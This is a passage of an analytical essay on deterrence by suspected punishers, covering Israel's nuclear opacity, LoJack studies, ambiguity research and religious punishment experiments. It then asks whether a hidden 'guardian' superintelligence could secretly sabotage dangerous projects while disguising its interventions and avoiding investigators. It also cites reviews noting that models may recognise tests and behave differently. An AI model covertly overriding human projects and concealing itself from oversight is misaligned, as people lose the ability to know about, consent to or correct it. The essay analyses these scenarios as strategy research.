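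Cohen's first step, easing the censorship, would be the least risky way to find out more. Israel could tighten the rules again if the neighbours reacted badly, but it could never take back an announcement.

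## Do people hold back from fear of a punisher they only suspect?

The argument over Israel's silence depends on what a few governments believed, and most of their records are closed. Individuals are easier to study, because thieves, drivers and religious believers often decide what to do without knowing whether anyone will catch them, and researchers can count what large numbers of them do.

### A tracker that thieves could not see

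LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in one of about 20 places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that the police recovered 95% of stolen cars with a LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. The company allows no sticker or other visible sign of the device, so a thief cannot tell which cars have one.

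The system started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. Because thieves could not avoid the protected cars, any deterrent effect would have to appear as a fall in car thefts overall. Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, and the economist Steven Levitt looked for such a fall in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). According to lecture slides on the study, titled *Lojack*, they used data from 1981 to 1994 for 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people, along with figures on each city's economy, police and age distribution.

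They estimated that every three LoJacks installed in a central city prevented one car theft a year, with a weaker effect in the rest of the state. Each percentage point of market share means ten more LoJacks per 1,000 cars, so about 3.3 fewer thefts a year. Thieves in the LoJack cities stole about 18 cars a year for every 1,000 residents, so each point cut thefts by about 19% if there was one car per resident, or by about 9% if there was one car for every two residents.

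Car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after LoJack arrived, but LoJack may not have caused all of the decline. In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) credits the 80% fall in American car theft between 1990 and 2020 to the engine immobiliser, which stops a car from starting without the right key. An immobiliser works by denial, so it would protect a car even from a thief who had never heard of it. Immobilisers are a less convincing explanation for Ayres and Levitt's findings, because fewer than 5% of new American cars had one in 1989 and they did not arrive city by city as LoJack did. Better policing in general is also an unlikely explanation, because other crimes hardly changed when LoJack arrived.

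LoJack's effect is surprising because so few cars had it, only about 2% after five years in a city. A teenager stealing one car for a joyride could almost ignore it. A professional could not, because the small risks add up. The slides give the example of a thief who steals 50 cars a year in a city where 3% of cars have a LoJack. The chance of taking at least one of them is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%,

and for a thief who steals 100 cars it is 95%.

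Even so, fear of arrest may not explain the whole fall in thefts. The arrest rate for stolen cars with a LoJack was three times the rate for other stolen cars. If 2% of cars have one, the average chance of arrest per theft is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 times what it was before. That 4% increase seems too small to make thieves give up a fifth or more of their thefts.

*The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) reports that LoJack helped the police arrest very active thieves and the owners of chop shops, which take stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. These people were otherwise unlikely to be caught. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops. Some of the fall in thefts therefore probably came from putting thieves in prison rather than from frightening others, and Ayres and Levitt's estimate does not show how much.

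The rest was presumably deterrence, and arrests are the most likely way thieves learned of the danger. They could not see the transmitters, but they could find out that someone who had stolen an ordinary-looking car had led the police to a chop shop. Research on young offenders supports this. Schubert and Mulvey, in *On Deterrence*, describe a study in which offenders raised their estimate of the risk by about 5% on average after each arrest and lowered it when they got away with a crime. People seem much worse at learning the overall risk of punishment. *Arrested Development*, a critique of deterrence research, reports that several studies compared people's beliefs about this risk with the real risk and found no relationship.

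A hidden device does not deter people who do not suspect it is there. Ayres (2007) describes a night he spent in a New Haven police car, tracking a stolen vehicle by its LoJack. The owner had bought the car second-hand, unaware of the device, and had arranged for a cousin to "steal" it so that he could claim the insurance. The signal led the police to the cousin's house, but the device had done nothing to discourage the fraud. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails to deter for the same reason, because it has been kept secret.

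In Mexico, by comparison, thieves knew which cars to avoid. From 2001 Ford installed LoJack in certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised this in the local media. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. However, thieves stole about 22 more cars of the same models each year in states without LoJack.

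Disclosure therefore protected the cars that had the device and shifted some thefts to other owners' cars. In the United States, secrecy spread the protection across every car in the city, so people who bought a LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit. A country with nuclear weapons mostly wants to protect itself, so Mexico's policy of disclosure suits it better. But people never had much doubt about whether a particular Ford had a LoJack, just as they have little doubt now about Israel's bomb.

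### When vague odds deter more, and when less

Thieves did not know which cars had LoJack, whereas Israel's enemies are unsure how likely a given attack is to bring a nuclear reply. Criminologists have studied the second kind of doubt by asking whether people who are unsure of the odds of punishment behave differently from people who think they know them.

The idea goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, whose notion of ambiguity came up in the model of Taiwan. Suppose a player wins $50 for drawing a red ball from an urn and loses $40 for drawing a blue one. One urn holds 50 balls of each colour. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture, with every mixture equally likely. Both bets are worth $5 on average, but most people prefer the urn whose contents they know, and some will pay to draw from it. If criminals feel the same way about the risk of arrest, the police could deter more crime without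 making more arrests, by being unpredictable.

Whether people hold back from fear of a punisher they only suspect depends on how high the risk seems. In a 1991 laboratory experiment on tax evasion, Jeff Casey and John Scholz varied both the chance of being caught and how vaguely they described it. Vagueness made people less willing to cheat when the chance was around 10%, but more willing when it was around 90%.

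In *On Ambiguity in Perceptions of Risk*, Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern outside the laboratory, using data from the Pathways to Desistance study of adolescent offenders. Ambiguity about the risk of punishment strengthened deterrence for crimes where the perceived risk was low and weakened it where the perceived risk was high. They had to infer how unsure each offender was because the data did not measure it directly.

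Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, showed 1,147 American drivers videos of a car speeding on a motorway, randomly varying the circumstances. The drivers estimated their chance of getting a ticket, said how sure they were of the estimate, and said how likely they would be to speed. On the whole, the less sure they were, the less willing they were to speed. Doubt discouraged them more when they thought a ticket was unlikely than when they thought it was likely.

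Barnum and Nagin's explanation is that each driver has a maximum risk he or she will accept. Suppose it is 30%. A driver who is confident that the risk is 20% will speed. A driver whose best guess is also 20%, but who thinks it could be anything from 0 to 40%, has to allow for a one-in-four chance that it is above 30%, and may slow down. If the best guess is 50%, a confident driver will not speed, but one who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 20% to 80% may speed in the hope that it is below 30%.

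The evidence is mixed. A 2016 study by Justin Pickett and colleagues found that people's estimates of the risk deterred them but that ambiguity had no separate effect. However, the researchers assumed that ambiguity would work in the same direction at every level of risk, so opposite effects at low and high risk could have cancelled out. Barnum and Nagin's study is also limited, because it relied on what drivers said they would do rather than on observed behavior.

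If governments react in the same way, a nuclear state should be vague about attacks that it would probably not answer with nuclear weapons and clear about those that it almost certainly would. Israel is silent about both. Its silence may do little harm if an invasion is meant to destroy the country, because enemies can guess the reply. Vagueness should help somewhat to deter smaller attacks, but the experiments give little indication of how much. Even the lowest risks they tested were around 10%, far above the chance that Israel would use a nuclear weapon over a border raid, and the drivers risked only a fine.

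### Gods who watch and punish

Many religions teach that a god sees what people do in secret and punishes them for it. Philosophers have argued that a hidden god coerces people less than an obvious one would, and anthropologists have studied whether belief in such a god changes behaviour at all.

In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues published results from eight places, including a Buddhist region of Siberia, Hindu communities in Fiji and Mauritius, and the part of Tanzania where the Hadza live by hunting. *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* lists site samples that total 591 people. In the main game, each player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two possible outcomes. In one version, the coins in one cup went to the player and the coins in the other went to a stranger of the same religion who lived far away.

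For each coin, the player silently chose a cup, then rolled a die that decided whether the coin went in that cup or the other one. Nobody else could know which cup the player had chosen, so cheating was easy and impossible to prove. An honest player would put about 15 coins in each cup. If strangers got much less than half of a group's coins, some players in that group must have cheated.

Players who thought their god knew more and punished more tended to leave more for the stranger. In 2019, Martin Lang and colleagues extended the work to 15 places and added a second game, in which players divided ten coins as they liked. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues describe the association Lang's team found as small but robust in *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023).

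Bendixen and his colleagues then used the same data to test whether it mattered what the god punished. They measured how much of each person's list of things that angered the god was moral, meaning that it concerned harming or helping other people. They had results from 1,028 to 1,077 players, depending on the version of the game. In a few places, such as Yasawa in Fiji, people who listed only moral offences were about five percentage points more likely to put a coin in the stranger's cup than people who listed none. But even there the data were consistent with almost no effect, and the researchers found no reliable pattern across the 15 places.

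This is a problem for the idea that people hold back because they know which acts will bring punishment. Bendixen and colleagues suggest that the games may have been too artificial. Players may not have thought that a god who hates murder and theft would care about coins in a cup. Car thieves could tell which crime LoJack would help punish, since the police use it only to find stolen cars.

The larger problem is that these are correlations. People who believe in a strict god may behave fairly because they are afraid, or because they grew up in families and congregations that taught them to be fair and punished them when they weren't. Fair-minded people may also find it natural to imagine a god who agrees with them.

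Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, tried to separate these explanations with 501 people, including Muslims, Buddhists and atheists, in 17 communities in north-western China. Each person chose two institutions from a list of charities, mosques and monasteries, and decided in public how much of 10 yuan to give to each. In villages and small towns, 70.5% of people gave everything, compared with 56.7% in large cities. People who took part in more religious activities also gave more, but those who believed more strongly in divine punishment did not.

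The same people also rolled dice out of sight and could keep more money by lying about the result. They were no more honest when the money they kept would otherwise have gone to a mosque or a monastery. Ge and colleagues conclude that people were protecting their reputations among neighbours who knew them. That fits the difference between villages and cities, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding that the number of onlookers made no clear difference to what people gave.

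Unlike correlations, experiments can show whether being reminded of a god changes how people behave, because the researcher decides who gets the reminder. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan had people unscramble sentences, some of which contained religious words such as "divine". Those who had seen the religious words gave more money to a stranger. This became one of the best-known findings in the field, but Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough found no such effect when they repeated the experiment in 2015, following a plan they had registered in advance.

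An open reminder may work better than a hidden one. Cathryn Townsend and colleagues reminded some players among the Ik of Uganda that supernatural punishment was possible, and those players gave more to a needy member of their community than players who got no reminder. This is better evidence that fear contributed to their giving. But the Ik already knew the stories, and reminding them of the punishment also reminded them what their community expects.

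Most of these players were also nearly certain that their god existed. In the inequality p × q × L > G, their p was close to 1, as it now is for Israel's enemies, and they could only guess at q. The studies therefore suggest that an unseen punisher can slightly influence people who are sure it exists, but they provide almost no evidence about a punisher that people think only might exist.

### What an attacking government can learn

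LoJack gives the strongest reason to think that suspicion can deter. Thieves could learn roughly how common it was and exactly what it did, and the police kept reminding them by making arrests. A government considering an attack on Israel knows about the weapon but has much less information about it. No country has ever suffered an Israeli nuclear strike, so the government has no past case to learn from, as thieves did when one of them led the police to a chop shop.

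Governments have seen attacks in 1973, 1991 and 2024 that brought no nuclear reply. If leaders learn as young offenders do, each of these should have lowered their estimate of the risk of launching another attack of the same size. Iran's second missile attack of 2024, which used more ballistic missiles than the first, is consistent with this. But Iran had new killings to avenge by then, so the first attack may not have changed its estimate of the risk.

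Leaders also start major wars far less often than professionals steal cars. A thief who steals 100 cars a year with a 2% risk of arrest each time will probably be arrested within the year, but a government that attacks once takes the risk only once. Nuclear deterrence has to compensate for this lower total risk with a more severe punishment. An arrested thief can also tell others what happened, while a government that guesses wrong about a nuclear weapon may not get a chance to learn from the mistake.

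## Could a hidden superintelligence deter in the same way?

Israel's enemies had satellite pictures, car thieves had news of arrests, and believers had what their families and priests told them. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task, that would give people much less evidence of itself. He calls it the "protector god". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes it as an almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI that makes people happy while letting them feel in control of their own destiny, and hides so well that many of them doubt it exists.

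As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a hidden superintelligence, so any conclusion about one has to come from reasoning about states and people.

Tegmark's protector god looks after human happiness in general. In another of his scenarios, a "gatekeeper" has the narrower task of stopping anyone from building a second superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. A guardian superintelligence would combine the two, hiding like the protector god but acting only to prevent catastrophes. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator", an AI that everybody knows is running society and enforcing strict rules, would be the equivalent of a declared arsenal.

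If many people doubt that the AI exists, others presumably believe in it, and their reasons matter a great deal. A few insiders might know about the AI while the public suspects it. This "suspected guardian" would be a form of opacity. Alternatively, nobody might know about the AI or have any particular reason to suspect it. This "unknown guardian" would be fully concealed.

### Whom it might deter

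A guardian would most need to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, making a pandemic weapon or using nuclear arms. Some of these people would be much harder to frighten than others.

A company or government building a superintelligence has budgets, investors and engineers, so it would notice if its projects kept failing and could decide to give up, though the enormous gain it expects would be a reason to continue. A state that makes a pandemic weapon has plenty to lose, but a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not, so only the prospect of failure could deter it. A leader about to use nuclear weapons may have minutes to decide and may believe that the country will otherwise be destroyed, which is a much more vivid fear than a suspicion about a hidden AI. The suspicion could even make war more likely, because a leader who expects the AI to disable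 missiles has less reason to fear the enemy's.

The punishment would also be different. Israel can threaten to destroy a city, but a guardian that did so would be causing the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Its penalties would more likely be ruined equipment, lost money, exposure or arrest, so L would be much smaller. On the other hand, q could be much higher. Israel would almost never use a nuclear weapon, whereas a guardian that could see every dangerous project might act against nearly all of them. In the earlier example q was 0.01 and L was 1,000. A guardian with a q of 1 and an L of only 10 gives the same product:

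0.01 × 1,000 = 1 × 10 = 10.

If G is 1, the attacker holds back in both cases when p is above 0.1. For Israel, p rose above 0.1 long ago without any declaration. The question is how a guardian could raise p that far without declaring itself.

### What would take the place of Dimona?

Outsiders could photograph the reactor at Dimona and estimate how much plutonium it made. A superintelligence would presumably need data centres full of chips, and outsiders could see the buildings and measure some of their electricity use. But data centres are common, and a photograph of one does not show what its computers are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it hard to follow even a rival country's progress towards superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes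 that even developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding weaknesses in software. Outsiders would have little chance of recognising a system that was also trying to escape notice.

Israel's secret also leaked. A suspected guardian would have insiders, and one of them might talk. Suppose 50 people know and each has a 1% chance of talking in any given year. The chance that at least one of them talks is

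1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

in a single year, and more than 99% over ten years. A leak can help opacity, as Vanunu's did, but documents about a secret AI would be much easier to forge than his photographs, and plenty of people already claim that hidden powers run the world. An unknown guardian would have no insiders to leak anything.

Israel's enemies can guess what its weapons are for, and they know from Hiroshima what such weapons do. The purpose of a suspected superintelligence would be far less obvious. Someone who believed an AI was wrecking laboratories would struggle at first to tell whether it was protecting humanity, working for the government that built it, or removing competitors before it took power. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, evidence of a weapon invites attack if it also suggests a "crazy" leader. Evidence of a superintelligence might similarly lead people to search for it and try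 to shut it down.

The insiders would know more, but they could be wrong about what they had built. People who check today's AI systems for hidden aims have limited confidence in their methods. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that its models' hidden or unintended aims posed a low risk of catastrophe. They were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk, and agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason would not apply to a superintelligence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026)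 also acknowledges that each of the company's methods falls short in some way.

Finally, the United States helped Israel keep its silence. A suspected guardian's partner would probably be the company or government that built it, and that partner would have a harder job. Most governments could tolerate an Israeli bomb because it did not threaten them, but a superintelligence under one country's influence would worry all of them and give them good reason to keep asking questions. An unknown guardian would have no partner and would have to deflect every inquiry itself.

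If people suspected that a superintelligence was secretly acting as a guardian, they could have some of the same kinds of evidence that made Israel's bomb believable, though each would be weaker. The only evidence for a guardian nobody knew about would be the effects of its interventions.

### How suspicion could grow

Suppose the head of a dangerous project thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a guardian exists. Suppose also that an unexplained failure of such a project is five times likelier if there is a guardian than if there is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each failure multiplies the odds by five. The odds start at 1 to 999, so after n failures

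p = 5ⁿ ÷ (5ⁿ + 999).

The table keeps G at 1 and q × L at 10.

| Unexplained failures | Belief in a guardian (p) | p × q × L | Does the project stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | No |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05 | No |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.24 | No |
| 3 | 11% | 1.1 | Yes |
| 4 | 38% | 3.8 | Yes |

The belief passes the threshold at the third failure, even though it started at a probability of 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, though, and there are several reasons to expect the real process to be slower.

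A failure strengthens belief in a hidden guardian only if it is more likely with a guardian than without one. A laboratory freezer breakdown that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged. Other people also have to hear about the failure. Car thieves could hear about one another's arrests, but a group making a pandemic weapon would not tell other groups that its cultures had died, so three groups might each see one failure and never learn of the other two.

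Projects that go well are evidence against the guardian's existence. Suppose unexplained failures hit half of all dangerous projects if there is a guardian and a tenth of them if there isn't, which is the same ratio of five. A project without such a failure then multiplies the odds of a guardian by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. One such project after three failures would lower the belief in a guardian from 11% to 6.5%, and the next project would go ahead.

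The example also leaves out every other explanation for a strange failure. Somebody whose equipment keeps breaking will probably suspect a foreign intelligence agency long before a hidden superintelligence. Suppose the project's head initially sees a 1 in 10 chance that an agency is sabotaging the work, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a guardian is, and a 0.899 chance that nobody is. If an agency also makes unexplained failures five times likelier, the two suspicions grow together, and the agency always remains 100 times likelier than the guardian. After three failures, belief in the guardian is

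(125 × 0.001) ÷ (125 × 0.001 + 125 × 0.1 + 0.899) ≈ 0.9%,

and it cannot reach 1% however many failures follow.

The project might still stop, but out of fear of the agency. More likely, its owners would improve their security, or their government would retaliate against the country it blamed. Belief in a guardian would rise much further only if no agency could have caused the failures, for example if the same fault struck sealed laboratories in several rival countries on one night.

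Even someone convinced that a guardian existed would have to work out its red line from the projects it had stopped. If it had ruined three laboratories, people might not know whether it objected to dangerous viruses, large computers or military secrecy. Some would abandon harmless research, while others would carry on with something dangerous because nothing quite like it had failed yet. The studies of unseen punishers are little help here, because most participants already believed in the punisher.

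### Fear makes it harder to hide

A guardian that disguised all its work perfectly would deter nobody, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. To be feared, it would have to cause failures that bad luck does not explain well, and investigators would study exactly those failures.

People would probably search for a hidden guardian before they held back from building a superintelligence. Giving up such a project might cost a government tens of billions, while a team of investigators would cost a few million. An official who put the chance of a guardian at 2.4% would have a very good reason to pay for the team, but none to cancel the project. If the search found nothing, suspicion would fall again. If it found something, the guardian would lose its secrecy before it had much deterrent effect.

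Careful disguise might only postpone this. Suppose 80% of dangerous projects fail for ordinary reasons, and a guardian makes all of them fail in ways that look ordinary. No single failure is suspicious, but each is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely if a guardian exists. An observer who starts out giving a guardian a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing would put the chance above 10% after 22 failures in a row. People would eventually notice that nobody succeeded, even if they could explain each failure. To prevent that, the guardian would have to let some projects succeed, which defeats its purpose if the projects are dangerous enough.

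Full concealment would therefore tend to turn into opacity, as Israel's did between 1958 and about 1970. Israel could tolerate the change because its weapons could deter only enemies who believed they existed. Whether a guardian could tolerate it depends on how people would react to learning that they had a protector they were never asked about.

A guardian might try to avoid the dilemma by warning people one at a time. It could show the head of a project something that only a superintelligence could have done, without leaving proof they could show others. That person's p would then be close to 1 while everyone else's stayed near zero. This resembles the second phase of South Africa's strategy, a private warning to one foreign power. But every warned person would become an insider, and some would talk. One wild story would be easy to dismiss, but a dozen similar stories from project leaders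 who had never met would be much stronger evidence than a dozen broken freezers.

### Would a guardian need to deter anyone?

Israel has to rely on the fear of punishment. A guardian that could stop any attempt could rely on denial instead, and it would protect people just as well if nobody knew it existed. This is the most basic difference between them, and it makes deterrence much less important for the guardian.

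Deterrence would still reduce the number of attempts. Suppose 100 groups would start a dangerous project over some period, and each intervention has a 2% chance of leaving conclusive evidence of a guardian. If it has to stop all 100, the chance that it exposes itself at least once is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If fear keeps 80 of the groups from starting, the guardian has to stop only 20, and the chance falls to 33%. But those 80 groups would need a reason to be afraid, so the guardian would have to reveal part of its secret before deterrence could protect the rest.

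A guardian that merely makes projects fail would also be a weak deterrent, because the inequality assumes some punishment beyond the failure itself. Suppose a project costs 1 and would bring in 10 if nobody stopped it. If the only penalty is the wasted cost, the project is worth starting as long as (1 − p) × 10 is greater than 1, which means any p below 90%. On the earlier assumptions, deterrence then takes six unexplained failures instead of three. If the prize is 100 times the cost, as the builders of a superintelligence might well believe, p has to pass 99%, which takes eight failures.

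Fear could also make the guardian's work harder. People who might otherwise order equipment openly and discuss their project by email might, if they suspected a guardian, work offline, spread the project over several sites and hurry. An all-powerful AI could ignore these precautions, but a merely very capable one could not, and it would lose some of its advantage by frightening people.

Deterrence might be worth the trouble for a fallible guardian, however. If the guardian stops 95% of attempts to cause a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, then deterring 80 of 100 attempts would reduce the expected number of disasters from five to one. A limited guardian therefore has the strongest reason to want a reputation, while an almost all-powerful one like Tegmark's would have little. But a limited guardian would also find it hardest to control what people learned about it.

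Either kind could do better by acting early, when each intervention would leave less evidence. Few people would investigate if it delayed a shipment of chips or arranged a better job offer elsewhere for a key engineer. But most people who order chips or study viruses never make anything dangerous, so the guardian would have to interfere with far more people than if it waited.

### A threat made in the open

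In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also rely on sabotage to stop dangerous AI projects, but they want everyone to know about the threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

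The sabotage itself can be secret. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare its covert forms to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. If covert sabotage isn't enough, a state can escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. But they insist that each state's readiness to do these things must be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a general war. A hidden guardian could not give that reassurance.

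*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, the Threat of Sabotage, which it says could be the default. It suggests that the threat alone could lead countries to restrain their own projects. It lists as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's.

These are also the closest real cases to a guardian's unexplained failures, and they are not encouraging. Stuxnet fed the plant's operators normal readings while the centrifuges were breaking, so that the damage would look like faulty equipment. Security researchers found the worm in 2010 after it had spread to computers outside the plant. Sabotage may have delayed both countries, but Iran went on enriching uranium and North Korea built its bomb.

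MIRI's essay gives the most systematic criticism of MAIM. It sets out seven conditions for deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble meeting most of them. The same conditions can be applied to a hidden guardian, assuming it is as capable as Tegmark imagines.

| Condition | States under MAIM, according to MIRI | A hidden guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because AI research advances in small steps | Probably met, since it could judge each case |
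| The deterrer can monitor the red line | Very hard from abroad | Met |
| The deterrer can communicate the red line | Hard, because the line is unclear | Not met |
| Others believe it is able to act | Doubtful, because sabotage mostly delays | Only if they suspect it exists |
| Others believe it is willing to act | Doubtful for open attacks | Unknown to them |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful, because the prize could be world dominance | Only if they are nearly sure of failing |
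| The other side weighs costs and benefits | Partly | Partly |

A guardian would be able to tell when to carry out a threat and make it work, which states may not be able to do. Unlike a state, though, it could not announce the threat while it stayed hidden.

The disagreement over MAIM is mostly about whether states can see and stop a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks has suggested that using thousands of AIs to do fully automated AI research should be a red line. He thinks such a project would take months to produce a superintelligence, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI replies that the project might move too fast for anyone to respond. MIRI also thinks it is circular to claim that the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

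MIRI is equally doubtful that sabotage would work. It says even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and a developer whose model has been tampered with can go back to an earlier copy. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going, but more slowly. To deter a determined state, the saboteurs would have to threaten something beyond the AI project. Deterrence would then rest on punishment instead of denial, which makes war more likely. MIRI would prefer a much earlier red line, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, because outsiders can monitor these activities.

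Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, likewise objects that AI development lacks the clear red lines and visibility that made nuclear deterrence effective. He adds that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. This weakens deterrence between states, because a victim that cannot identify its attacker cannot learn to respect that attacker's threats. A hidden guardian would depend on this uncertainty about who attacked to stay hidden, so it would lose deterrence too.

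*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival. It adds that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a working system of deterrence. This reasonably answers those who think MAIM is too dangerous to try, but it does not show that the sabotage would succeed.

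A guardian could become harder to hide as surveillance improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that closer monitoring and better security may make covert sabotage less and less feasible, leaving states with only missile attacks to threaten. Deterrence that relied on missile attacks would be dangerously unstable. If states could no longer sabotage one another in secret, the head of a project would also have much less reason to blame an unexplained failure on a foreign agency, and would be far more likely to suspect something else.

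## What would a guardian gain and lose by staying hidden?

A guardian powerful enough to stop people from making pandemic weapons might also be able to choose how much they knew about it. It could remain unknown, remain suspected, or declare itself by proving that it existed and saying what it forbade. The table assumes that its powers and aims are the same in all three cases.

| | Declared | Suspected | Unknown |
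|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Strong, if people believe its threats | Weak and patchy | None |
| Resistance | Open and organised | Searches and precautions | None before exposure |
| Self-government | People know the limits and can object to them | People argue about rumours | People feel free but cannot object |
| Trust | Depends on its record | Low, because nobody can check anything | Unaffected before exposure, perhaps very low after it |

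### What secrecy protects

Some military capabilities, unlike a new tank, stop working once the enemy learns about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The Americans were very good at this and kept it secret, because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover even some of the ability. A state cannot deter anyone with a capability like this while keeping it secret, but it may lose the capability by proving what it can do.

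A guardian that worked through flaws in software would have the same problem, since people could repair the flaws or keep dangerous work off networks. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and the enemy might be unable to counter it. By that standard, a guardian with many methods could risk declaring itself, while a more limited one should hide, even though it has more to gain from frightening people.

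Suppose 100 groups want to cause a disaster, and an unknown guardian stops 95% of them because none has taken precautions against it, so five succeed. Suppose also that groups that know about the guardian take precautions, and it stops only 80% of those that try. A declared guardian must then deter 75 of the 100 groups to do as well, so that only five of the remaining 25 succeed. A suspected guardian may do worse than either. If rumours make all the groups careful but deter only 30 of them, 14 of the remaining 70 succeed.

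These numbers are invented, and groups that only suspect a guardian exists might not know what to guard against. They might still spend heavily on defences. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses how states can exploit this by revealing just enough about a weapon that rivals waste money defending against something they only partly understand. A guardian would not want hospitals and universities to waste money this way, but they would hear the rumours too.

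A guardian could also reveal its existence but hide its location. Britain openly has nuclear weapons and keeps the positions of its missile submarines secret, so an enemy knows about the threat but doesn't know where to attack the submarines. According to Green and Long, the Americans let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false details about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. Similarly, a declared guardian could demonstrate its abilities and conceal its methods and computers. People would have more reason to search for it than if they didn't know it existed, but it would keep much of the protection of secrecy.

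### Does hiding leave people freer?

Secrecy might also spare people the feeling that something rules them. Philosophers of religion use a version of this argument to explain why God, if he exists, has not made his existence obvious. In *Coercion and the Hiddenness of God* (1993), the Christian philosopher Michael Murray argues that if people were vividly aware of God, the threat of hell would force them to behave well, and they could no longer freely choose between good and evil.

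Murray compares this with a robbery. Most people hand over their money to a robber with a gun because they have no reasonable alternative, and for Murray that lack of an alternative makes a threat coercive. In the recorded lecture *Divine Hiddenness*, Spiegel (2024) explains three factors that determine how strongly a threat compels someone. Compulsion rises with the threat's strength, meaning how harmful the consequences would be, and with its imminence, which covers how likely they are, how soon they would come and how clear the threat is. It falls with wantonness, meaning how little the person cares about their own welfare.

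Murray then asks which of these God could have adjusted to leave people free. Eternal damnation is as strong as a threat can be, and Christian scripture presents it as certain for the wicked. Making people careless of their own welfare would be irresponsible. The delay before punishment reduces the pressure a little. The remaining factor is how clear the threat is. In a passage reprinted on a philosophy course's blog, *One Kind of Response to Divine Hiddenness* (2013), Murray concludes that God reduces the pressure by "making the existence of the threat epistemically ambiguous". C. S. Lewis had made a similar point in *The Screwtape Letters*, where a senior demon explains that God cannot use "the irresistible and the indisputable" because his own plan forbids it.

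Most of Murray's factors are in the inequality p × q × L > G. Strength is L, the likelihood of punishment is q, and the clarity of the threat is close to p. Delay and wantonness both make a person give L less weight. Suppose q × L is 10 and G is 1. Somebody who puts p at 5% expects to lose only 0.5 and can reasonably go ahead, so they are free in Murray's sense but also undeterred. The guardian can preserve freedom by hiding only if it weakens its own threat, because both depend on p.

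A God who wants people to do good for its own sake may accept that some will choose evil. A guardian that wants nobody to release a virus can allow that choice only if it relies on denial. Somebody who tries to release a virus, and fails because an unknown guardian has secretly killed the culture, has still made a real choice, and the intended victims are safe. This is probably the best argument for full concealment, but it doesn't protect much freedom that anyone values. Few people want to make a pandemic weapon, and an open threat against making one would coerce the rest about as much as the law against murder does. More freedom is at stake with superintelligence, which many governments and companies might want to build for respectable reasons.

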